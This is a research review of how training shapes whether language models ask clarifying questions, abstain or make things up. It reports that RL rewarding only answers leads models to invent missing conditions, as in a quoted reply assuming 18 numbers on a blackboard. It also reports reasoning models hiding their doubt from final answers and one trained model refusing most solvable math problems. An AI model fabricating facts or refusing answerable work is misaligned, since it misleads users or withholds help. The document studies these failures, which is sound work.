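There is good evidence that simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and made assistants look more successful than they were with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did, so a model trained on that feedback might not learn which questions annoy people.

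*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping assistants with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching the model that played the user changed an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users overstated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a model trained with them might misjudge when to ask those users for clarification.

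Some simulators did better in *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers math tutoring and document writing. Those given a profile of a user's background and writing style ranked assistants much as people did, with a correlation of about 0.7. But this agreement doesn't show that the simulators are realistic enough to train an assistant.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen assistant that differed only in which model simulated the user, then had 283 people compare the assistants. People preferred the copy trained with a role-playing language model to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, they preferred the trained copy 58% of the time.

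In tests on written tasks from WildChat, using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did. Suh and colleagues rewarded good conversations in general, not clarifying questions specifically, so their figures don't show how much a better simulator would improve the timing of a model's questions. But Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy all tested their models only with simulated users, so those models may well ask at the wrong times when people reply.

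## Supervised examples of when to ask

SFT can change how often a model asks for clarification, without RL or a simulated user. After training on conversations that include clarifying questions, two small models went from almost never asking about ambiguous requests to asking about roughly 70% of them. How well a model chooses when to ask depends on the examples, especially on whether they include clear requests that look ambiguous. None of these experiments tested whether a model that learns to ask also makes up fewer facts.

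### Prompting as a first attempt

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) tried to get models to ask for clarification only when a question was ambiguous, without training them. They gave the model a few labeled examples and prompted it to judge whether a new question was ambiguous. If it judged that the question was, they prompted it again to write a clarifying question. They tested an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT on pairs of trivia questions such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" and "Where in England was she born?" A correct answer earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the model had first asked for clarification of a question that was already clear.

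The model scored 34% by default, 38% when told to ask about ambiguous questions, 48% when it always asked, and 54% with CLAM. But a question about an unnamed "she" is easy to recognize as incomplete. On PACIFIC's financial questions, Li and colleagues found that a Qwen model without further training, when given the option to ask, asked about 41.0% of clear requests and only 32.9% of ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 3 and Gemma never chose to answer directly under one prompt that told them to reason first.

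Kuhn and colleagues suspected that models rarely ask because their training data contain few conversations with clarifying questions, but they didn't test this. They describe an early experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 on such conversations. The fine-tuned model answered ambiguous questions slightly more accurately, but 44.5% of the requests it treated as clear were ambiguous.

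### Fine-tuning on financial conversations

Su and Healey had more success with PACIFIC in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026). In one conversation about a kefir company, the user asks for net sales from "cream and other". The data cover both 2018 and 2019, so the assistant asks which year the user means. Su and Healey trained the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC conversations for eight passes. The table shows how often each model asked, and how often it both took the right action and ended with a correct answer.

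| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Correct when ambiguous | Correct when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before SFT | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3, after SFT | 68.1% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5, before SFT | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5, after SFT | 71.3% | 0.9% | 12.8% | 35.4% |

Both models learned to ask about ambiguous requests without asking many questions about clear ones. Su and Healey write that both became slightly worse at answering clear requests directly, but their figures show this only for Llama. Qwen asked fewer needless questions after training.

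The final answers were much worse. The percentages imply that the test had 320 ambiguous turns. Llama asked for clarification on 218 of them and ended with the right answer on 62. (The zeros before training are partly a result of the scoring, since a lucky guess on an ambiguous turn counts as a failure.)

Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining problem is using the user's reply. Their results don't fully isolate that problem, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" unless the model's question matched the stored one. A model that asked for the wrong information therefore got no help. The financial questions were also hard even when they were clear. On clear turns where Llama rightly chose not to ask, 38% of its answers were correct, compared with 28% after it asked on ambiguous turns. Qwen's figures were 36% and 18%, a larger drop.

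Some of the labels are also debatable. In another conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in stock-based compensation between two years, and the stored reply is a question about which type of compensation the user means. The table includes a total, which is arguably what most people would mean, but a model that used it would count as guessing.

In a further test, GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence reason for each stored reply, for example that the table has figures for two years. Training Llama on these reasons as well lowered its overall share of correct final answers from 34.0% to 25.0%. When Llama also received the reasons during testing, it asked on 95.6% of ambiguous turns, but only 12.2% of those turns ended with a correct answer. The reasons were based on the stored replies, so Llama could tell from them when to ask, but this evidently wasn't enough for it to answer correctly.

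Examples can also teach a model what to ask. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, removed a necessary fact from the material supplied with each HotpotQA question. Llama 3 8B wrote up to 40 clarifying questions for each one, stopping when one got the missing fact from another model. After fine-tuning on the successful questions, Llama's questions recovered 37.2% of the performance lost by removing the fact, up from 26.9%. Repeating the original question recovered 22.5%, so fine-tuning increased the advantage over that baseline from 4.4 to 14.7 percentage points. A fact was missing every time, so the training included no examples where asking was unnecessary.

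### Changing the share of clarifying questions

Su and Healey also had GPT-4o extend each training conversation by three turns. They varied the share of these added turns in which the assistant asked a clarifying question, from 10% to 90%.

| Added turns with a clarifying question | Llama asks when ambiguous | Llama correct overall | Qwen asks when ambiguous | Qwen correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
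| 10% | 75.3% | 38.5% | 75.0% | 33.2% |
| 30% | 79.7% | 37.6% | 70.0% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 40.7% | 75.6% | 34.2% |
| 70% | 78.1% | 38.5% | 71.9% | 34.7% |
| 90% | 75.6% | 38.9% | 79.4% | 33.5% |

The share made little difference to how often the models asked or how often they were right. GPT-4o wrote some turns in which the user asks something ambiguous and the assistant asks what they mean, and others in which the user asks something clear and the assistant answers. Because the assistant never answered an ambiguous question directly in these added turns, the experiment didn't vary how often it asked rather than answered when a question was ambiguous. The result therefore doesn't contradict the idea that models copy the proportions in their training data.

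Su and Healey changed how many training examples had ambiguous requests like "When did the Giants last make the playoffs?", but the reply to these was always a clarifying question like "Which team?" A model that can recognize ambiguous requests should therefore learn the same behavior from each mix. The experiment tests whether SFT still works when ambiguous requests are rare or common, but not what happens when some of them get a confident answer in the training data.

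The original conversations also stayed in the training set, which narrowed the range. Two of the eight turns in the kefir conversation contain clarifying questions. Adding three turns would make the overall share of turns with clarifying questions roughly 21% at the lowest setting and 43% at the highest.

Su and Healey's judge marked final answers only as right or wrong, so the scores don't show how many of the wrong figures were made up.

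### Questions that the model finds ambiguous

Whether a question seems ambiguous to a model depends on what the model knows. If it has heard of only one "national championship", it has no reason to ask which one the user means. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, therefore choose training examples by the model's own view of them. Their method, APA, has five steps:

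1. The model tries to answer AmbigQA's training questions, and the researchers set aside those it already handles correctly.
2. The model rewrites each of the others, adding details if the question seems unclear.
3. The researchers measure how uncertain the model is about the words of both versions.
4. If the rewrite reduces this uncertainty by more than 0.1, they treat the original as ambiguous and pair it with a request for clarification.
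5. They fine-tune the model on these pairs and an equal number of the questions set aside in the first step.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For the token at position i, it is

Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that the model could produce there. Averaging over the whole question gives H, and

information gain = H(original question) − H(rewritten question)

If the average is 2.0 for the original question and 1.6 for the rewrite, the gain is 0.4, so the question counts as ambiguous. One model rewrote "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 novel by Aldous Huxley. The gain was above the threshold, so the training reply became a question about which edition the user meant. AmbigQA labels the original question clear, but calling it ambiguous seems more accurate because editions differ in length.

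The measure has weaknesses. Adding predictable words can lower the average without clarifying what the user meant, and the model can make up the details it adds. For example, it placed the song "Don't Mess Around with Jim" in the 1960s, although it came out in 1972. In that case, the gain was too small for the question to count as ambiguous.

For Llama 2 7B, APA selected 3,088 training examples, compared with 10,036 in the full set. The table shows F1 for detecting ambiguous questions, which falls when a model misses ambiguous questions or asks about clear ones. In the first two test sets, the ambiguous questions leave out a place or a date. For the other two, GPT-4o rewrote clear trivia questions to make them vague. The first row gives the score for a model that always asks, calculated from the number of ambiguous and clear questions.

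| Training examples | Place | Date | TriviaQA | FreebaseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always asking | 33.8 | 38.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Full set | 41.5 | 36.9 | 71.3 | 80.3 |
| 3,088 chosen at random | 37.2 | 33.7 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Known clear questions, random ambiguous ones | 39.3 | 38.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| APA | 43.1 | 41.9 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

APA did best on all four with less than a third of the data. On the questions about dates, it was the only method that did better than always asking. Kim and colleagues also report that models trained with APA were the least likely of the trained models to ask about clear questions they had answered correctly before training.

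Part of the gain may come from the clear examples rather than the ambiguous ones. APA's clear examples are all questions the model could already answer, whereas a random selection includes some it couldn't, and Gekhman and colleagues found that training on facts that are new to a model can do harm. The fourth row combines APA's clear examples with a random choice of the questions labelled ambiguous in AmbigQA. This combination beats the fully random selection on all four test sets, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially for dates.

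APA may also teach the model to ask for clarification when a question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, because its candidates include clear questions that the model got wrong. The scoring wouldn't reveal this, since it counts any reply containing a phrase such as "not sure" or "unclear" as a clarification request.

This confusion can lead a model to make up an ambiguity. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes models that base clarifying questions on the variation among their own possible answers. When the answers varied because the models lacked the relevant fact, they sometimes attributed the variation to an ambiguity that wasn't there. That is arguably better than asserting a wrong answer, but the user then has to choose between meanings that don't exist. Such a model may need examples of declining to answer as well as of asking.

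### Questions that only look ambiguous

A model can learn to ask whenever it sees words like "this" or "which one". *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) prevents this with hard negatives, which are clear requests that look ambiguous. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already said they work in the Northeast division.

To find hard negatives, He and colleagues asked Mistral Large 3 to read conversations and add an ambiguous final question to each. The model often failed because the earlier conversation made the question's meaning clear. Human reviewers kept the ambiguous questions as examples of when to ask and used the rest as hard negatives. The dataset, ClariEdge, has 1,071 ambiguous examples, 2,000 plainly clear ones and 821 hard negatives. Some examples include documents found by a search tool.

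They used 3,509 of these examples to fine-tune small models from IBM's Granite family with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The models either write a clarifying question or output "CLEAR", in which case another model can answer. The table shows how often each model asked on the 383 test examples.

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when plainly clear | Asks on hard negatives |
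|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 27.5% | 51.9% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 12.0% | 44.3% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, fine-tuned without hard negatives | 97.1% | 2.5% | 64.6% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for including hard negatives in training. Without hard negatives, the model asked about nearly two thirds of the clear requests that looked ambiguous. It also asked about more of the truly ambiguous requests, because it asked about almost anything that looked unclear. Removing the hard negatives made the training set smaller and raised the share of ambiguous examples from 28% to 35%, which could have made the model ask more in general. But it still asked about very few plainly clear requests, so the main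 effect was on requests that looked ambiguous.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less fair because the Granite models trained on examples made the same way as the test, while the OpenAI models had only written instructions. The labels for hard negatives are also less certain than the others. When two of the researchers independently labeled 80 test examples, they disagreed on four, all among the 20 hard negatives.

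The training carried over to new subjects. Banking and telecommunications weren't in the training data, but the fine-tuned Granite 4.0 Micro asked clarifying questions in response to 87.3% of ambiguous requests in banking and 82.5% in telecommunications. It did so for 6.9% and 10.7% of hard negatives, compared with 70.8% and 61.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fine-tuned Granite 4.1 3B made no errors when the prompt included search results, but that part of the test had no hard negatives. A harder version could include documents about several parks when the user has already named one.

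### Pairing the right action with the wrong one

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses preference pairs in which one reply asks a clarifying question and the other answers. Its method, ACT, starts with a conversation in which the assistant either asks or answers, treats that reply as preferred, and has Google's Gemini Ultra write a rejected reply that does the opposite. For an ambiguous question about a company's liabilities, "Which year are you asking about?" would be preferred to a dollar amount. If the question already named the year, the dollar amount would be preferred to a clarifying question.

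During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it takes the wrong action, its reply becomes the rejected one. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply becomes preferred or rejected depending on the final answer. ACT therefore also uses labels based on the outcome. The model then learns from each pair with DPO.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, a chat model, on small sets of PACIFIC conversations. They don't report how often it asked about ambiguous and unambiguous requests, but we can estimate this from the accuracy and F1 they report for its choice of action, because about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. The last column is F1 for final answers in conversations where the model had asked a clarifying question.

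| Conversations | Training | Asks when ambiguous, estimate | Asks when clear, estimate | Answer F1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SFT | 35% | 3.4% | 43.5 |
| 50 | ACT | 58% | 1.7% | 57.2 |
| 250 | SFT | 76% | 3.6% | 56.7 |
| 250 | ACT | 75% | 1.5% | 62.0 |

With 50 conversations, ACT made the model ask about many more ambiguous requests and roughly halved its needless questions. With 250, SFT matched ACT on ambiguous requests but still led to more needless questions. Su and Healey also got good results from SFT on this dataset. Surprisingly, the model Li and colleagues prepared for RL never asked after SFT on clarification conversations from PACIFIC. The difference may come from how they built the examples or how long they trained, but no one has compared the three methods directly.

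The contrast between asking and answering in the preference pairs seems to be important. With 50 training conversations, Chen and colleagues' method scored 82.2 for choosing the right action, averaging the F1 for asking and for answering. The score fell to 63.2 when they chose the preferred and rejected actions at random. When they instead preferred replies from a larger Gemini model to those from a smaller one, regardless of whether the replies asked a question, the score was 59.4, below the 69.0 for SFT. Preference pairs can therefore be worse than plain examples if they reward general quality and not the right action.

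Earlier preference training didn't prevent the model from learning to ask. Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, the preference dataset in which replies with questions tend to lose. With ACT it scored 82.2, compared with 75.7 for Mistral without that training. So even if UltraFeedback discourages asking, 50 conversations were enough to undo some of that effect, at least for financial questions.

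ACT worked less well on some datasets. On Abg-CoQA's questions about passages, it scored 53.3 with 250 training conversations, while a model that always answered would score about 47. In a third task, the model turned requests into database queries. Chen and colleagues had made some of the requests ambiguous by systematically altering clear ones. With 250 training conversations, models trained with either SFT or ACT chose correctly between asking and answering more than 99% of the time, but only about half of their final queries returned the right result. As in Su and Healey's experiment, the models learned when to ask more easily than how to give the right answer.

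Preference pairs can also discourage made-up details in clarifying questions. *RAC* (2026) trains a model to write clarifying questions based on search results. To make rejected examples, it mixes in predictions from a model not grounded in those results, which adds irrelevant or unsupported details. After SFT alone, the model sometimes invented details, such as a "season 17" that the search results didn't support. After DPO, its questions stayed closer to the results.

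### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies how many ambiguous requests get a direct answer in the fine-tuning data and then measures how often the model asks and how often it makes things up. Su and Healey varied how common ambiguous requests were, but not how the assistant responded to them. Zhang and colleagues compared training on only direct answers with training on only clarifying questions, but didn't test whether the model trained on direct answers invented more facts. The other experiments changed which examples taught the model to ask and scored its choice of action or its final answer.

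PACIFIC would suit such an experiment. Its tables contain the answer to each reading of an ambiguous question, so training on unknown facts couldn't explain any increase in fabrication. Researchers could replace 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the clarifying questions in the ambiguous training turns with the correct figure for one year. Every version would also need the same examples of declining to answer, so that the model had an alternative to inventing an answer.

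The test would also need clear questions about figures missing from the table and about obscure facts with no table provided, to show whether a model that had learned to guess what users mean had also learned to guess at facts.

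## Training data that removes or restores "I don't know"

A model can stop saying "I don't know" even if its training data contain no ambiguous requests. In one experiment, RL on solvable math problems nearly eliminated the phrase, and models began to make up missing conditions. Making a tenth of the problems unsolvable largely reversed this in three of the four models. Other methods also get models to abstain again, but some make them decline questions they could answer. A model that learns to decline may still not say what information it needs.

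### Math problems with a missing condition

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them to have no definite answer. The model could delete a condition, make one vague, add an unrealistic one, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged about 87% successful.

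In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The numbers run from 1 to 69, and the erased one is 7. The altered version leaves out "beginning with 1". Two copies of a model, trained differently, responded as follows.

| Training | Reasoning | Final answer |
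|---|---|---|
| RL on solvable problems only | Assumes that there were 18 numbers | 37 |
| RL with some unsolvable problems | Notes that many sets of numbers would fit | "I don't know." |

The arithmetic behind 37 is correct, since the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 have that average. But the numbers from 1 to 69 without 7 have the same average, and nothing in the problem suggests that there were 18 numbers to begin with. The model made up that condition, and the user could have corrected it if the answer had included it.

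### Rewarding only answers

Song and colleagues told the models in every question to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. But in ordinary RL, every problem was solvable and only a correct answer earned a point, so "I don't know" always scored 0, while a guess sometimes earned a point.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 8% of the unsolvable problems in a set called UMWP, down from 30%. In some cases, the refusal rate fell by more than 80% in relative terms. The starting rates were already low, as the models had refused to answer at most about a fifth of unanswerable questions on average before RL.

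Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary RL, then for RL with the altered problems. The last column is an unweighted average over five sets of solvable problems.

| Model | Declines, altered problems | Declines, UMWP | Declines, factual questions | Accuracy, solvable problems |
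|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

This is strong evidence that rewarding only answers leads models to invent missing information. Each comparison uses two copies of the same model, trained identically except for a tenth of the problems. How many numbers were on an imaginary blackboard isn't a fact the model could have learned, so forgetting can't explain the false assumption. The models were also explicitly allowed to say "I don't know", but they almost never did until that response could earn a reward.

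The refusal rates only roughly measure how often models make things up. Song and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if its final answer was "I don't know", so a reply that instead gave a formula or pointed out the missing condition would count as a failure to refuse. They didn't measure how many of the remaining replies contained a made-up condition.

The experiment also shows that models can learn to make things up without ambiguous training data. The problems in ordinary RL were complete, so training never rewarded the models for choosing one reading of an unclear question. They only learned to attempt an answer to every question. Training on ambiguous questions with a single stored answer could teach the same behavior, but this experiment didn't test that.

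### How many unsolvable problems to include

A simple calculation suggests why the share of unsolvable problems matters. Let u be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, given what the model can tell about it, and s the model's chance of solving it if it is solvable. Under Song and colleagues' reward, declining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)s, so declining is better when

u > (1 − u)s

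Suppose the model can't tell which problems are unsolvable. If unsolvable problems make up 10% of the training set, declining scores better than answering only on problems the model would solve less than about 11% of the time. If they make up half, declining always scores at least as well as answering, so the model may learn to decline everything it isn't sure it can solve.

The results roughly fit this. A share of 1% made little difference to refusals. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. Part of that loss may simply be because those models had only half as many solvable problems to practice on. The small math model hardly changed at 10%, but at 30% it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions and kept most of its accuracy.

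The effect carried over from math to SelfAware, a test of factual questions such as "Where are all aliens located?" But every question in that test was unanswerable, and all the tests with answerable questions were math. A model that declined every factual question would get a perfect score on SelfAware, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% doesn't show that it can tell unanswerable factual questions from answerable ones.

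### Underspecified questions and reasoning training

The loss of abstention also occurs in models other than those Song and colleagues trained. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model shouldn't answer definitively. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. In three of the datasets, they made math and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as abstention, including requests for clarification.

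Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The decline extended to math and science, the subjects they had trained on most. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. When one of them, s1.1, was given more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

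More reasoning can help when the task is to decide which questions to attempt. In *TRIAGE* (2026), models planned how to divide a limited number of tokens among questions. Ten models gave no tokens to an average of 47% of the unanswerable questions with extended reasoning, and 26% without it. So the problem in AbstentionBench may come less from the reasoning than from the models' tendency to end it with an answer.

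Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its fine-tuning. SFT and DPO improved abstention in most categories, but for questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's level. The researchers suspect that the SFT data contained too few such questions. The last stage, RL with rewards for verifiably correct answers, made abstention worse overall.

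CoCoNot examples make up only about 1% of the Tülu 3 mixture, and only some of them are incomplete requests. They evidently didn't prevent the drop. It might have been larger without them, but Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test a version without CoCoNot.

Newer models can still have this problem. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol multiple-choice medical questions without warning it that some had no answer. The model got 94.6% of the answerable ones right, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was correct. A warning might have helped, since GPT-4o, an older model, went from 3.7% to between 44% and 52% when the prompt mentioned that some questions might be unanswerable.

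### Recognizing an impossible question and answering it

One possible explanation is that models recognize these questions but don't connect that recognition with declining to answer, as Du and Hu found for impossible math and code questions. Along the internal direction they identified, an impossible question scored higher than an answerable one about 94% of the time, averaged over 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

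This direction's similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests averaged 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The samples checked contained essentially no plain refusals of impossible questions.

Du and Hu also compared six chat models with base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. The base models could already distinguish impossible math questions from answerable ones, and the two directions had little in common in these models too. The gap between recognizing an impossible question and refusing to answer it therefore existed before fine-tuning and remained afterward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models, which register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't decline to answer it.

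If the same is true of problems with missing conditions, RL may have changed how Song and colleagues' models responded without making them worse at noticing that conditions were missing. That could also explain why a fairly small number of unsolvable problems restored the refusals so quickly. But Du and Hu studied questions that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero, and their method worked less well on questions about a passage. On math and code, pushing Mistral 7B's internal state along the recognition direction changed its behavior by 33 to 44 percentage points more than a random push did. On questions that a passage did answer, the push made four models act as if the answer was missing only 4 to 24 points more often than a random push. Du and Hu couldn't reliably measure the opposite effect, because the models almost never declined questions whose answer was missing.

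### Marking answers as sure or unsure

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tried to restore "I don't know" through supervised fine-tuning. They had a model answer each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the dataset's answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The trained model answers a question and then states whether it is sure, so a developer can hide the answers marked unsure.

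They scored the results by average precision, which is 100 when every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. On subjects outside the training data, LLaMA 13B scored 77.3 on factual questions, compared with 64.1 after ordinary SFT. On exam questions, it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4. The smaller LLaMA 7B scored 74.6 on the factual questions, lower than its 78.1 after ordinary SFT.

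This labeling can go wrong with ambiguous questions. Suppose the question is when the Giants last made the playoffs, the stored answer is "The 2022 season", and the model can answer correctly for both the baseball and football teams. If it answers for the baseball team, its training example will end in "I am unsure", although it can date both appearances. If it answers for the football team, the example will end in "I am sure", although the question is unclear. Neither example teaches the model that the user could clarify which team they meant.

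Teaching a model to express doubt about some questions can also make it decline others. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of R-Tuning on factual questions. If 256 attempts at a question produced no correct answer, they replaced the answer in the training data with "I don't know". The trained model declined 91.3% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

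A math problem looks unlike anything in that training set, so the model may have defaulted to "I don't know", as in Kang and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar questions. SFT on short factual answers had evidently also damaged the model's math, since a copy trained on stored answers alone never declined to answer and got 83.7% of the math problems wrong. The version that could say "I don't know" at least avoided most of the wrong answers.

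### Questions about things that do not exist

R-Tuning requires a separate test of what each model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking about terms that don't exist. A model created the terms by combining common words into plausible phrases. The researchers kept 676 that they couldn't find through three search engines or in a large collection of training text.

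The HypoTermInstruct dataset has 11,151 questions. Many combine a real term with an invented one, and the example reply explains the real term and says the invented one doesn't seem to exist. The rest use only real terms, which should discourage the model from declining to answer everything.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained 400 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same settings and number of training examples, but one had about 13% of its ordinary instructions replaced with HypoTermInstruct. The table shows the median change from this replacement, in percentage points. The first column measures how well models handle questions about invented terms, and FactScore measures factual accuracy.

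| Starting model | Invented terms | FactScore | Direct refusals on real terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | +1.15 | +0.86 | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | +1.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | +25.91 | +0.61 | +1.41 |

The method caused little over-refusal. Models said slightly more often that they didn't know a real term, but they also ignored real terms less often, so they gave more useful answers overall. Gemma's gain on invented terms was large. In at least half of the pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model must have outscored the best untrained model in the comparison, a 405-billion-parameter Llama that scored 20.7.

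However, FactScore rose by less than one point in every case. A model that has learned to doubt strange phrases may still make up details about a real but obscure person. Llama's small gains are harder to interpret because the researchers chose training settings at random. Some learning rates were very low, so the median includes runs in which the model may have learned little from any of the examples.

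### Separate scores for errors and abstentions

Wei and colleagues' main method uses RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule gives the same scores when its confidence threshold is 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of three-way score to a 2019 question-answering paper.

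Wei and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same question. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score −1, training favors neither. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, training makes it more likely. But if the replies also include a correct answer, that answer scores higher than "I don't know", so training can favor answering.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it had to answer without search results.

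| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on stored answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

SFT on stored answers eliminated abstention and raised the share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points, even though most of the questions were not about missing information. RL with the separate score cut wrong answers by more than half and lost only about one correct answer in thirty. The RL-trained model abstained about as often as R-Tuning but chose better when to abstain. It declined only 2.7% of the GSM8K problems and kept its accuracy there.

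If p is the probability that an answer is right and r is the score for abstaining, answering is better when 2p − 1 > r, or

p > (1 + r)/2

Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on questions with search results. The measured changes follow the formula.

| Score for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
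| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstaining scores 0, so a model that is 70% sure the user means the football team should still answer without asking. This reward therefore discourages made-up facts more than guesses about what users mean. One of the four test sets, Natural Questions, can count a true answer as wrong if it fits another reading of the question. If the training questions have the same flaw, the model loses a point for such an answer and may learn to abstain when it could have answered after one clarifying question.

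Several papers propose changes to this kind of reward. *TIAR* (2026) drops the fixed threshold of 50% and adjusts the score for abstaining according to how often the model's attempts succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) keeps the scores of 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one, but trains models to be less specific when they are less sure. That could also help with some ambiguous requests, since "the early 2020s" is true of both Giants teams.

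Training with these rewards can also stall. If all the sampled replies to a question are "I don't know", they all score 0, and GRPO has no better reply to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed scores for abstention fall short for a similar reason, and that rewarding only correct answers suppresses abstention entirely. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes such collapses and favors having the model report its confidence and scoring that report for accuracy.

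### Declining without asking

"I don't know" is an honest reply to the altered blackboard problem, but it doesn't help the user, who could easily have added "beginning with 1". *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore rewards a model for identifying what is missing. Its example asks for x² + y without defining y. A reply of "I don't know" to such a question scores 0.3, and one that also points out the missing value scores 1.

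Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on example explanations and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows what happened when parts of this training were left out.

| Training | Correct when answerable | Declines when answerable | Declines when unanswerable | Declines and explains correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
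| RL only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| SFT and RL | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

With RL alone, the model declined about two thirds of the unanswerable questions but rarely gave the right reason. Learning to decline therefore doesn't teach a model what to ask for, even when the reward favors a correct explanation. The model seems to need examples first, perhaps because RL can't reinforce explanations the model almost never produces.

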